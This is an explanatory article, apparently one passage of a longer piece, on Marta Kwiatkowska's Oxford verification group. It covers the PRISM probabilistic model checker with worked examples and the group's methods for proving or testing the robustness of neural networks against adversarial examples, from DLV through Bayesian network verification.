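# Marta Kwiatkowska's Oxford group: verifying neural networks and autonomous systems

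## From Birmingham to Oxford, 1994–2016: checking systems that behave randomly

Marta Kwiatkowska is Professor of Computing Systems at the University of Oxford and a Fellow of Trinity College. She leads the Quantitative Automated Verification and Synthesis (QAVAS) group in the Department of Computer Science, which develops automated techniques meant to guarantee that computing systems run safely, reliably and on time. The group's best-known product is PRISM, a free program that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to do what its designers intend. Since 2016 the group has also worked on neural networks.

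### Basic terms

Formal verification uses algorithms to prove that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property, or to find a counterexample. Unlike testing, which examines a limited number of runs, it covers every behaviour the model allows, including those no tester would think to try.

A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always correct for the given model and property. It is complete if it always settles the question instead of returning "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. It is harder to stay sound and still settle most of the cases that people care about.

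A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer, such as a photograph of a road sign with a few altered pixels that the network misclassifies as a different sign. High accuracy on ordinary test images does not rule out such inputs, so some researchers want proofs about networks as well as test scores.

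### The people and the projects

Kwiatkowska taught in Kraków and Leicester before joining the University of Birmingham as a lecturer in 1994. She became a professor there in 2001 and at Oxford in 2007, according to Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska*. The field she took up, probabilistic model checking, already had some theory. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) traces the first algorithms to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found this hard to do by hand, especially when several processes ran at once.

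Her two long-standing collaborators both began as her doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page on her students and staff. Gethin Norman wrote his thesis on the mathematics of probabilistic processes between 1994 and 1997. David Parker wrote his, on implementing model checking for probabilistic systems, between 1998 and 2002. Work on PRISM also started in 1998, and the first public release was in 2001. The team moved to Oxford in July 2007. Its own history of the tool starts in Birmingham, although the citation in ETAPS's *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award* credits all 25 years of development to Oxford. Norman later went to Glasgow and Parker returned to Birmingham for some years, but the three have continued to publish about the tool together.

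In 2010 the European Research Council (ERC) awarded Kwiatkowska an Advanced Grant of about 2 million euros for a project called VERIWARE, "From software verification to everyware verification". "Everyware" means computing built into everyday objects. The project employed Parker and supported doctoral theses on medical devices, DNA nanotechnology and systems whose parts compete.

The University of Oxford's biography *Marta Kwiatkowska* and the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* list honours including the Royal Society Milner Award (2018), the BCS Lovelace Medal (2019) and the Van Wijngaarden Award. They also list two prizes for PRISM, the 2016 HVC Award and the 2024 Test-of-Time Tool Award from ETAPS, a European forum for software science.

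### How PRISM works

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker: it takes a description of a system with random behaviour and computes the probability, or the expected cost, of events that the user specifies. The description is a text file made up of modules, usually one for each component. A module has variables with a finite range and a set of guarded commands, each of the form

`[action] guard -> update;`

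The guard is a condition on the variables. When it holds, the command may fire, and the update gives the new values with their probabilities. Commands in different modules that share an action label fire together. PRISM computes every combination of values the modules can reach, and the resulting graph of states and probabilities is the model.

The simplest kind of model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which every step has fixed probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker illustrate it with a network protocol called Zeroconf in *Advances and Challenges of Probabilistic Model Checking*. A device joining a small network picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends four probes to check whether another device already has it. Let *q* be the chance that the address is taken and *p* the chance that a probe gets no reply. Any reply sends the device back to the start, so the probability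 *x* of ending up with a clashing address satisfies *x* = *q*(*p*⁴ + (1 − *p*⁴)*x*). With *q* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.1, *x* is about one in a million. Checking a Markov chain mostly means solving equations like this one, with one unknown per state.

Continuous-time Markov chains replace the fixed steps with random delays, which makes them suitable for modelling equipment failures and chemical reactions. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. In each state someone or something picks an action, and the next state is then determined by chance. A strategy is a rule for picking the actions. The choices can represent the decisions of a robot's controller, the actions of an attacker, or the unknown order in which parallel processes take their turns. By April 2024 PRISM covered 12 types of model, including games between several agents (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *PRISM*, 2024).

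Users state their questions in probabilistic temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as F ("eventually") and U ("until"), and with operators for probability (P) and expected reward or cost (R). Some examples:

- `P<=0.15 [ !failA U failB ]`: the probability that component B fails before component A is at most 0.15.
- `Pmax=? [ F lost ]`: what is the highest probability, over all strategies, that the protocol loses a message?
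- `Rmin=? [ F goal ]`: what is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal?

A query on an MDP can be used for verification or synthesis. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines verification as showing that a property holds under every possible strategy, and synthesis as finding one strategy under which it holds. Verification is appropriate when an adversary makes the choices. If the designer makes them, synthesis produces a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy the property.

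### A small example

Suppose a robot starts in state s0 and has two ways to go. "Short" reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and a hazard with probability 0.2. "Long" moves the robot to s1 or leaves it in s0, each with probability 0.5. From s1 the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and the hazard with 0.1. In PRISM's language:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 2 = goal, 3 = hazard
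  [short] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [go]    s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [end]   s>1 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` stands for the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, which PRISM usually computes by value iteration. It gives the goal the value 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of its successors, always taking the best action. After the first pass, s1 has the value 0.9 and s0 has 0.8, from "short". In the second pass, "long" is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, which is more than the 0.8 from "short". The third pass gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.875. The gap to 0.9 halves with each pass, so the value of s0 tends to 0.9, and the best strategy is to choose "long" whenever the robot is in s0.

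Value iteration must stop after a finite number of passes, and in this example it always stops slightly below the true value. A small change between two passes does not prove that the true value is near. Interval iteration, a variant that PRISM added in version 4.4 in 2017, also runs a second sequence downwards from 1. In the example that sequence goes 1, 0.95, 0.925, so after three passes the true value must lie between 0.875 and 0.925. These numerical bounds are sound in the sense defined above.

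The user may also want the robot to finish quickly. "Short" takes 1 step. "Long" takes an expected 3, because the robot needs two attempts on average to leave s0 and one more step from s1. If the user wants the highest chance of success within an expected 2 steps, "long" is too slow and "short" uses only one of the two steps. The robot can reach a success probability of 0.85 in an expected 2 steps by tossing a fair coin once at the start and sticking to the result, or by trying "long" once and switching to "short" if it has not moved. Both strategies need more than the current state, either a coin or memory. Finding such strategies is called multi-objective synthesis. Kwiatkowska developed algorithms for this with Kousha Etessami, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis, and a typical use is to trade the chance of finishing a task against battery life. In this example, the best trade-offs form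 a straight line between the results for "short" and "long".

### Coping with size

The running time for an MDP grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combinations. PRISM originally handled this by storing models as decision diagrams, the subject of Parker's thesis. A binary decision diagram encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states as a graph that branches on one bit at a time, with identical parts of the graph stored only once. A multi-terminal diagram ends in numbers instead of yes or no, so it can hold a whole table of transition probabilities. When a model is regular, for instance because it contains several copies of the same device, the diagram can stay small even with billions of states. Irregular models gain much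 less, and PRISM offers conventional storage for them.

MDPs advance in discrete steps, so they are poorly suited to modelling time-outs and deadlines. Probabilistic timed automata add real-valued clocks, but these make the state space infinite. For a slightly restricted class of these automata, a technique called digital clocks allows the clocks only whole-number values, which reduces the problem to a finite MDP.

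Assume-guarantee verification checks components separately, which helps when each one is small enough to verify but the combined system is too large. The first check shows that one component satisfies some property A with at least a given probability. The second shows that the other component has the property the designer wants when placed in any system where A holds with at least that probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that this worked on case studies where checking the whole system at once had failed, and that a learning algorithm can find a suitable A automatically.

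Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and estimates the answer with a stated confidence. It doesn't need to build the state space, so it scales to models of almost any size, though a precise answer may take very many runs. Plain sampling does not work for MDPs, because their choices have no probabilities to sample from. For large MDPs, researchers have therefore combined simulation with value iteration, using simulated runs to find the states that most affect the answer and focusing the computation on them.

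### What the tool found

Bluetooth device discovery shows how large these models can get. Two devices cannot communicate until one has found the other. The searching device hops among 32 frequencies, while the other listens for 11.25 milliseconds at a time and sleeps for more than half a second in between. The time discovery takes depends on the state of the two clocks and on a random wait that prevents collisions between replies. In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled the process from the official specification as 32 Markov chains with over 3 × 10¹⁰ states each, covering 17,179,869,184 possible starting configurations. The worst-case expected discovery time was at most 5.17 seconds, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*. A simulation would have averaged over a sample of the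 starting configurations. Duflot and colleagues also show how a seemingly harmless extra assumption about probabilities, of the sort that simulations need, leads to wrong performance figures.

Norman, Parker and colleagues (2005) applied PRISM to nanotechnology, using it to analyse NAND multiplexing, John von Neumann's scheme for getting reliable results from unreliable logic gates by running many copies in parallel. In *Evaluating the Reliability of NAND Multiplexing with PRISM*, they computed how reliability changes with small variations in the behaviour of the parts, and found errors in reliability bounds that other researchers had recently derived by hand and published.

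The biological work went in the opposite direction, from a model to the laboratory. Fibroblast growth factor (FGF) is a protein that sets off a chain of reactions inside cells, and biologists did not fully understand what each component of the chain contributed. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Complex Biological Pathways*, Heath, Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied PRISM to a complex biological system. Kwiatkowska and Heath (2009), in *Biological Pathways as Communicating Computer Systems*, explain that even a modest pathway allows a daunting number of possible experiments, and that a program biologists can query helps them choose which are worth doing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report in their 2025 survey that laboratory experiments later confirmed the outputs of the FGF model. This is stronger support than most verification results get, because it tests the model as well as the calculation.

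To check pacemakers, the group connected a model of the device to a model of the heart and computed the probability that the device works correctly. The basic safety requirement was a heart rate of 60 to 100 beats per minute, and later studies also optimised energy use and the heart's output. Because hearts differ, a result for one patient requires a heart model fitted to that patient, and the group later worked on estimating the model's parameters. Researchers have also used PRISM to find flaws in designs for DNA computing devices and to analyse security protocols for anonymity and contract signing.

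Probabilistic model checking works on one finite network at a time, so it cannot prove a claim about networks of every size. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting positions make a particular self-stabilising algorithm slowest. Model checking confirmed the conjecture for individual networks, but a proof for all sizes took more than ten further years.

### Who uses it, and what a result depends on

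The PRISM news page records 10,000 downloads by March 2008, 25,000 by February 2012 and 50,000 by November 2015, the latest count it gives. PRISM's announcement of the ETAPS award (2024) cited over 850 research papers about the tool, its applications and work built on it, and mentioned industrial projects at Fujitsu (cloud computing), Honeywell (fault-tolerant architectures) and TRW Automotive (airbags). By 2026 the PRISM bibliography had 973 entries. That total overstates outside use somewhat because it includes the team's own papers, but the team had already counted more than 400 papers by external groups in January 2021. PRISM is still being developed, and its download page dates version 4.11 to 9 October 2026. Other probabilistic model checkers now exist, including Storm and the Modest toolset, and many tools have adopted PRISM's modelling language.

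Every number that PRISM computes describes a model, and a person has to write that model, supply the probabilities and decide what to leave out. The Bluetooth study models one searching device and one listening device, so two listeners never reply at once, and it treats clock drift as negligible. Duflot and colleagues give reasons for these choices that look good, but no algorithm checks them. If a supplier gives the wrong failure rate for an airbag sensor, a proof about the airbag that uses that rate will still succeed.

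Researchers can model hand-written software from its code, or a protocol from its published specification. But a self-driving car's perception software learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can write it down as a few dozen guarded commands. In November 2016 Kwiatkowska and colleagues listed such software among their field's open challenges, saying that it offers no guarantees and that it is not clear how it works. They noted "some progress towards safety verification for neural networks", which her group was by then working on.

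## The first safety proofs for neural networks, 2016–2019

A trained neural network is in one respect easier to verify than a Bluetooth device, because it is already a precise mathematical function and nobody has to write a model of it by hand. The difficulty is in stating the property to verify. The designers of a protocol can state what it should do, but nobody has a formula for the right label for a photograph, which is whatever a person would see in it.

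In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues took one image at a time and required the network to give the same answer for all images so close to it that a person could not tell them apart. They did not try to specify the correct label for every image. The team, all then at Oxford, presented the work in 2017 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification.

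### Local robustness and the maximal safe radius

Let N(x) be the class that a network assigns to an input x, where x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The network is locally robust at x within distance d if

`N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d`

The double bars stand for a distance, and researchers use several kinds. If two pixels change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the Manhattan distance (L1) is 0.7, the Euclidean distance (L2) is 0.5, and the largest single change (L∞) is 0.4. The Hamming distance (L0), which counts the changed pixels, is 2.

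The maximal safe radius is the largest distance within which the class does not change, or equivalently the distance to the nearest adversarial example:

`MSR(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : N(x′) ≠ N(x) }`

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on this radius, and a proof of local robustness gives a lower bound. Attack programs can't give a lower bound because they only search for adversarial examples.

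The definition does not require the label to be correct. A network that misclassifies an image of a stop sign, and gives all nearby images the same wrong label, is locally robust at that image. The user also has to choose d. If d is too large, the region will include images that a person would label differently.

### How DLV searches a region

Huang and colleagues built a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification). It can start at the input or at a hidden layer, and it works in four steps:

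1. **Region.** The user sets how many neurons in the starting layer may vary, and how far. DLV picks the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, because changes to these seem most likely to alter the class. The region is a box around their current values.
2. **Manipulations.** A manipulation moves some of the chosen values up or down by a fixed step. Manipulations are meant to represent things like scratches, bad camera angles or weather. Applying them repeatedly produces a branching tree of points spread over the whole region.
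3. **Search.** DLV checks the class at the points in the tree. If the class changes somewhere, DLV looks for an input image that produces that point, and discards the point if there is none. If the class never changes, the verdict for this layer is "safe".
4. **Refinement.** DLV moves to the next layer, where it computes a region that covers the previous one and a set of finer manipulations. It then searches again, and stops when it finds a misclassification or reaches the output layer.

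DLV relies heavily on Z3, an existing solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. It uses Z3 to compute the regions and step sizes for deeper layers, to search within a layer and to map points back to images.

To keep the search manageable, DLV also divides the chosen neurons into small groups, called features, and assumes the groups are independent. In the test on handwritten digits, it allowed up to 150 neurons to vary, in groups of five. That means 30 searches of order 2⁵ instead of one of order 2¹⁵⁰. But if the groups interact, the search can miss adversarial examples.

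### What DLV found

The team trained the digit network on MNIST, a standard collection. The network had 600,810 parameters and was more than 99% accurate. For most images, DLV found a change that altered the classification by modifying fewer than 100 of the 21,632 neurons in the first hidden layer. When at most 40 neurons could vary, DLV was able to work through the whole network and report "safe" for some images. On a network with 1,250,858 parameters for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find an adversarial example.

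The most striking examples came from German traffic signs. The network classified a stop sign correctly with confidence 1.0, but in about 20 minutes DLV altered the sign so that the network classified it as a 30 speed limit with confidence 0.79. Within seconds, DLV altered an 80 limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 limit with confidence 0.99.

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attack methods on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, and the Jacobian saliency map method repeatedly alters the pixels with the most influence on the output. At its largest setting, with up to 450 neurons changed, DLV found adversarial examples for 98% of the images, compared with 97.2% for the gradient method and 99% for the saliency method. The saliency method's examples were much closer to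 the originals, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for DLV and 0.32 for the gradient method. DLV was therefore a competitive attack but not the best, and its main claim to novelty was the guarantee.

### How much the guarantee covers

A manipulation is minimal if no finer step would reveal a class change that its two endpoints miss. The central theorem is that if all manipulations are minimal and the search finds no class change, the network is safe throughout the region. But Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is "not practical".

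For digital images, a search could in principle avoid this problem by changing pixels one unit at a time, because each pixel has only 256 possible values. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each may go up one unit, go down one unit or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ combinations, more than 10³⁷⁴. DLV uses larger steps instead. It also relaxes the refinement condition, because the exact version led to steps too small for a practical search.

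According to the paper, the method is complete only under the minimality assumption, meaning that it finds any adversarial example that exists. Without that assumption, the method is unsound in this report's terms, because it can miss an adversarial example and wrongly return a "safe" verdict.

This happened in one of the team's own tests. They trained a small network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, then used DLV to check a square region with sides of length 2. At the input layer, DLV checked nine points, found the same class at all of them and declared the region safe, even though the curve runs through it. The search at the first hidden layer then found a misclassification. Refinement corrected the false verdict here, but the same error could occur at a later layer if the steps are too coarse.

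The largest test used VGG16, a network with 138,357,544 parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV changed the classification of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 neurons in the second layer. It reported another sign as safe, but that result covers 20,000 selected neurons out of the 3,211,264 in that layer, or about 0.6%. The result also doesn't translate into a distance between images, so a user cannot tell how much the photograph itself may change.

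### Reluplex: exact answers for small networks

At the same conference, Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford presented *Reluplex* (2017), which encodes the whole network exactly, without a grid. It applies to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is linear in each of its two cases, but a network with n of them can have 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It allows some ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when the same ReLU needs repeated repair.

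To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If there is none, the property holds for every real-valued input in the region. Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They proved that 42 of them never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. In tests of local robustness, Reluplex found an adversarial input within an L∞ distance of 0.05 of one test point and proved that there was none within 0.025, so the maximal safe radius at that point lies between those two distances. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

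Each team pointed out a weakness in the other's method. Katz and colleagues observed that a "safe" result from the Oxford method depends on the finite set of points correctly representing the infinite region. Huang and colleagues replied, in the final version of their paper, that their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLUs and that it was unclear whether an exact encoding could scale that far. Both points were fair, since the choice in 2017 was between an exact method for a few hundred ReLUs and a partial search of a much larger network. Reluplex also had a soundness gap because it used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Later verifiers, many of them built on bound propagation, could handle larger networks.

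### DeepGO: closing the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its value never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Knowing K therefore makes it possible to use sampled values to prove limits on the function's values between the samples. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) showed that the common types of layer, including some that Reluplex could not handle, all have Lipschitz constants. The paper's tool, DeepGO, uses the constant to find guaranteed limits on a network's output.

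Here is an invented example. Let f be a safety margin, the network's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the closest rival, as one pixel goes from 0 to 1. The class stays the same as long as f is positive. Suppose that K = 2, f(0) = 1.0 and f(1) = 0.8. Moving right from 0, f can fall no faster than the line 1.0 − 2x. Moving left from 1, it can fall no faster than 0.8 − 2(1 − x). The lines cross at x = 0.55, at a height of −0.1. In general, the lower bound between two samples at a and b is

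`(f(a) + f(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2`

A lower bound of −0.1 is inconclusive because the margin might still dip below zero. A third sample, f(0.5) = 0.7, gives a bound of 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 on the left half and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on the right half. Both are positive, so three evaluations are enough to prove safety for every value of the pixel. DeepGO would have taken its third sample at 0.55, where the first bound is lowest. It keeps adding samples until the lower bound and the smallest value found so far differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

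The proof is valid only if K is at least as large as the true constant. A smaller K makes the search faster, so Ruan and colleagues describe a shortcut that estimates K by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring samples and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. They argue that the estimate ends up above the true constant as the samples become dense, but a real run stops after finitely many samples. In the example, the slope between the first two samples is only 0.2. With a factor of 1.5, the estimate would be K = 0.3 and the lower bound would rise to 0.75. The program would then declare the pixel safe after two samples, although a function with a true constant of 2 could still fall below zero between them. A sound result needs a constant derived from the network's weights.

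DeepGO handles several pixels by nesting the searches. To evaluate one value of the first pixel, it must minimise over the second, which requires minimising over the third, and so on. If each search takes 10 evaluations, two pixels take 100 and eight take 100 million. The number of neurons matters much less, since it affects only the time for a single evaluation.

On six small networks with just two inputs, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, while Reluplex timed out on four of them. Those networks had up to 1,000 neurons, so the comparison favoured DeepGO, whose running time depends on the number of inputs. For MNIST, the team shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and let 8 of the 196 pixels vary. For one image of a 0, they proved that no change to those 8 pixels could lower the network's confidence below 74.36%, so the network would still classify it as a 0. None of the seven networks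 they tested was safe for every image and every group of pixels.

### Games between two players

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, applied the Lipschitz idea to the maximal safe radius of whole images. They placed a grid with spacing τ over the set of possible images. Every image with n pixel values is within a Euclidean distance of τ√n/2 of a grid point. If the network's confidence margin at every grid point is large enough, given the spacing and the Lipschitz constants, no misclassified image can lie between correctly classified grid points. The distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid then exceeds the true radius by at most τ√n/2.

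Their tool, DeepGame, explores the grid as a two-player game. The first player selects a feature, here a group of pixels, and the second changes one pixel in it by τ. Play continues until the class changes or the image has moved too far from the original. To find the maximal safe radius, the players cooperate to reach the nearest adversarial example. Wu and colleagues put the size of the game tree at roughly 1000²⁰ even for small images, far too large for the value iteration that PRISM uses, so they approximate the answer from both sides:

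- Monte Carlo tree search plays many partly random games and concentrates on the promising branches. Each adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound on the radius.
- A* search expands the position with the smallest estimated total distance to a misclassification. The estimate uses the Lipschitz constant and is never too high. Once the search has ruled out all positions up to some distance, that distance is a lower bound.

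For an MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound on the true radius was 2.84 and the lower bound was 0.012, both in Euclidean distance. Turning eight black pixels white changes an image by about 2.83, and changing one pixel by three of its 255 grey levels changes it by about 0.012. The bounds converge in theory, but the time needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and single steps of the A* search went from taking minutes to taking hours as the tree grew. The gap between the bounds widened when the team let more of the image vary within a fixed budget.

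In a second version of the game, the players compete. The first player now tries to prevent a misclassification by choosing the features that are hardest to exploit, so the result shows whether some part of the image resists manipulation. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the team found adversarial examples in every feature when they allowed a distance above 1.75, but at least one feature was robust at a distance of 0.48.

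### Methods that mainly find faults

DeepGame grew out of a testing method that needs no access to the network's weights. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used a standard image-processing algorithm, SIFT, to find the parts of a picture that stand out to a human viewer. A tree search then concentrated its changes on those parts. The paper includes a safety theorem, but the theorem requires a fine enough grid and a complete search, and the experiments stopped long before the search was complete. In practice, the method can find faults but cannot prove that there are none.

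Wicker, then a visiting undergraduate, and his two co-authors tested a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures, with an accuracy above 90%. Each picture consists of 37,632 numbers. Changing an average of 4.85 of them altered the network's answer, and the search took 0.303 seconds per picture. In one case, the network classified a red light as green with 90% confidence after a change to one pixel. When the team tried to make the network answer "green", they succeeded on all of the roughly 500 pictures that it had not already put in that class. They point out that a real car would also use other sensors.

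Wicker and colleagues also showed that an adversarial example can keep working when the camera moves. They printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances, and an object-recognition network still misclassified it. They were responding to a claim that adversarial examples matter little in practice because they stop working when the camera moves. One photograph is not enough to tell how many adversarial examples keep working.

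*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defined a network's global robustness as its average maximal safe radius over a test set, using the Hamming distance. The method gives proofs under a Lipschitz assumption. It checks every single pixel, then every pair, then every triple, and raises the lower bound each time it finds no misclassification. For a small MNIST network, the average was 2.1 pixels, and the estimate after the first round was within 7% of that. "Global" refers only to the chosen test images, and the average can hide individual images with a much smaller radius.

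The group developed the testing tool DeepConcolic with Daniel Kroening, a verification researcher at Oxford. The tool alternates between running a network on concrete inputs and solving constraints symbolically to find inputs that exercise new parts of the network. A common measure of such tests is neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test activates. Ruan and colleagues report coverage of 97.60% on MNIST and 84.98% on CIFAR-10 for DeepConcolic, compared with roughly 78% to 83% for an earlier tool, DeepXplore. High coverage makes a test suite more thorough but does not prove the network safe, because a neuron can work correctly on one input and fail on another.

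In 2019 Wicker and Kwiatkowska studied networks that recognise three-dimensional objects from point clouds, the sets of points that laser scanners produce. They searched for the points whose removal does the most damage, and found that hiding at most 6.5% of the occupied input space could reduce the accuracy of leading networks to zero. Their method, again a search for faults, showed that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

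## Wider guarantees for neural networks, 2019–2026

On 1 October 2019 the group began FUN2MODEL, a five-year project funded by a £2.4 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, according to the University of Oxford's *Projects* page. Kwiatkowska led it, with Parker as external collaborator. Its aims included guaranteeing that decisions based on machine learning are safe, robust and fair, and modelling agents that combine learning with logical reasoning, according to the European Commission's CORDIS record, *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*. The work on neural networks involved faster proofs of local robustness and proofs of several other properties.

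### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The group's search methods continued to improve for a time. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a traffic sign for which DeepGame's lower bound on the maximal safe radius had reached 1.463, with an upper bound of about 3. But a search that visits points one by one must account for the space between them. Bound propagation, developed mainly outside the group, avoids this by passing a whole region through the network at once.

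Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain it with a toy network, part of which is

```
z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y1 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2)
```

Both inputs range from −1 to 1. Suppose the task is to prove that y1 never exceeds 7. The simplest method tracks a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2, and y1 is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This limit is correct but too high to prove that y1 stays at or below 7. The true maximum is 6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The method overestimates because it bounds each neuron separately, although z1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and z2 only when x2 = −1.

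One remedy is to split the region in two at x2 = 0. Where x2 is negative or zero, z1 is at most 1 and z2 at most 2, so y1 is at most 7. In the other half, z1 is at most 2 and z2 at most 1, so y1 is at most 5. Together these limits prove the property. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes limits for a region, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits the region and tries again on the pieces.

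Linear relaxation tightens the limits without splitting. It bounds each neuron by a formula in the inputs instead of a single number. If the input h of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints:

`ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)`

For h between −2 and 2 the right-hand side is h/2 + 1. Using this for both z1 and z2 gives

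`z1 + 3·z2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + 3(x1 − x2)/2 + 3 = 2·x1 − x2 + 4`

which is at most 7. The x2 terms partly cancel, which is exactly what the plain intervals missed. A similar line bounds the ReLU from below, and a ReLU whose input never changes sign needs no approximation at all.

To prove that y1 never exceeds 6, the verifier can combine the two ideas and split on a neuron instead of an input. If x1 + x2 is at least 0, z1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, and the relaxed limit becomes 2.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 3. If x1 + x2 is negative, z1 is 0 and the limit is 1.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 3. Neither can exceed 6, so one split is enough to find the true maximum. Splitting on every ReLU would always determine whether a property holds, but the number of cases grows exponentially, the same problem that limited Reluplex. Practical verifiers depend on limits tight enough to discard most cases early.

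### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, and the resulting network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which gives higher probability to weights that fit the training data. To make a prediction, a program draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages the network's outputs. If the outputs differ from one set to another, the prediction is uncertain.

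Local robustness needs a new definition here, because there is no single network to check. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) uses

`P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w of { f^w(x) is in S for every x in T }`

where T is a region of inputs, S is a set of acceptable outputs and f^w is the network with weights w. A value of 0.85 means that 85% of the networks one might draw are safe on the whole of T. It does not mean that each network is safe on 85% of the inputs.

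The method computes a lower bound on this probability:

1. Choose a box of weights, meaning a range for each weight.
2. Propagate bounds through the network, treating both the inputs and the weights as ranges. A weight between 0.8 and 1.2 times an input between 0.5 and 1 gives a product between 0.4 and 1.2.
3. If all possible outputs lie in S, every network in the box is safe. Add the posterior probability of the box to the total.
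4. Repeat with other boxes that do not overlap the first.

If one safe box has probability 0.55 and a second, disjoint one has 0.30, the probability of safety is at least 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is undecided, and some or all of the networks it covers may also be safe.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang acknowledge that the methods do not scale beyond small networks. When the posterior treats the weights as independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges. With 1,000 weights and ranges that each hold 99% of a weight's probability, the box holds only about 0.004%. For the box to hold 90%, each range must hold about 99.99%, but wider ranges loosen the propagated bounds and make the safety proof more likely to fail. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add that standard Bayesian inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, which matters because the guarantee holds only for the posterior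 that the training program computed.

Training can make robustness easier to prove. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Wicker, Kwiatkowska and four co-authors changed the training objective to account for the worst input in a small region around each example. They report that this allowed the first non-trivial robustness certificates for Bayesian neural networks. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports that computing the safety probability exactly is infeasible even for moderately sized networks, and offers two algorithms with provably tighter lower bounds than earlier methods.

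The group also studied Gaussian processes, which predict from a new input's similarity to the training examples and likewise provide uncertainty estimates. Patane, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used branch-and-bound to compute upper and lower limits on their predictions over a region of inputs, and proved that the limits converge to the true values.

### Preimages: how much of a region is safe

A verifier that finds one adversarial example reports that the property fails, whether the failure affects half the region or a tiny part of it. Preimage approximation starts from the required output and works back to a set of inputs guaranteed to produce it. The size of that set shows how much of the region is provably safe.

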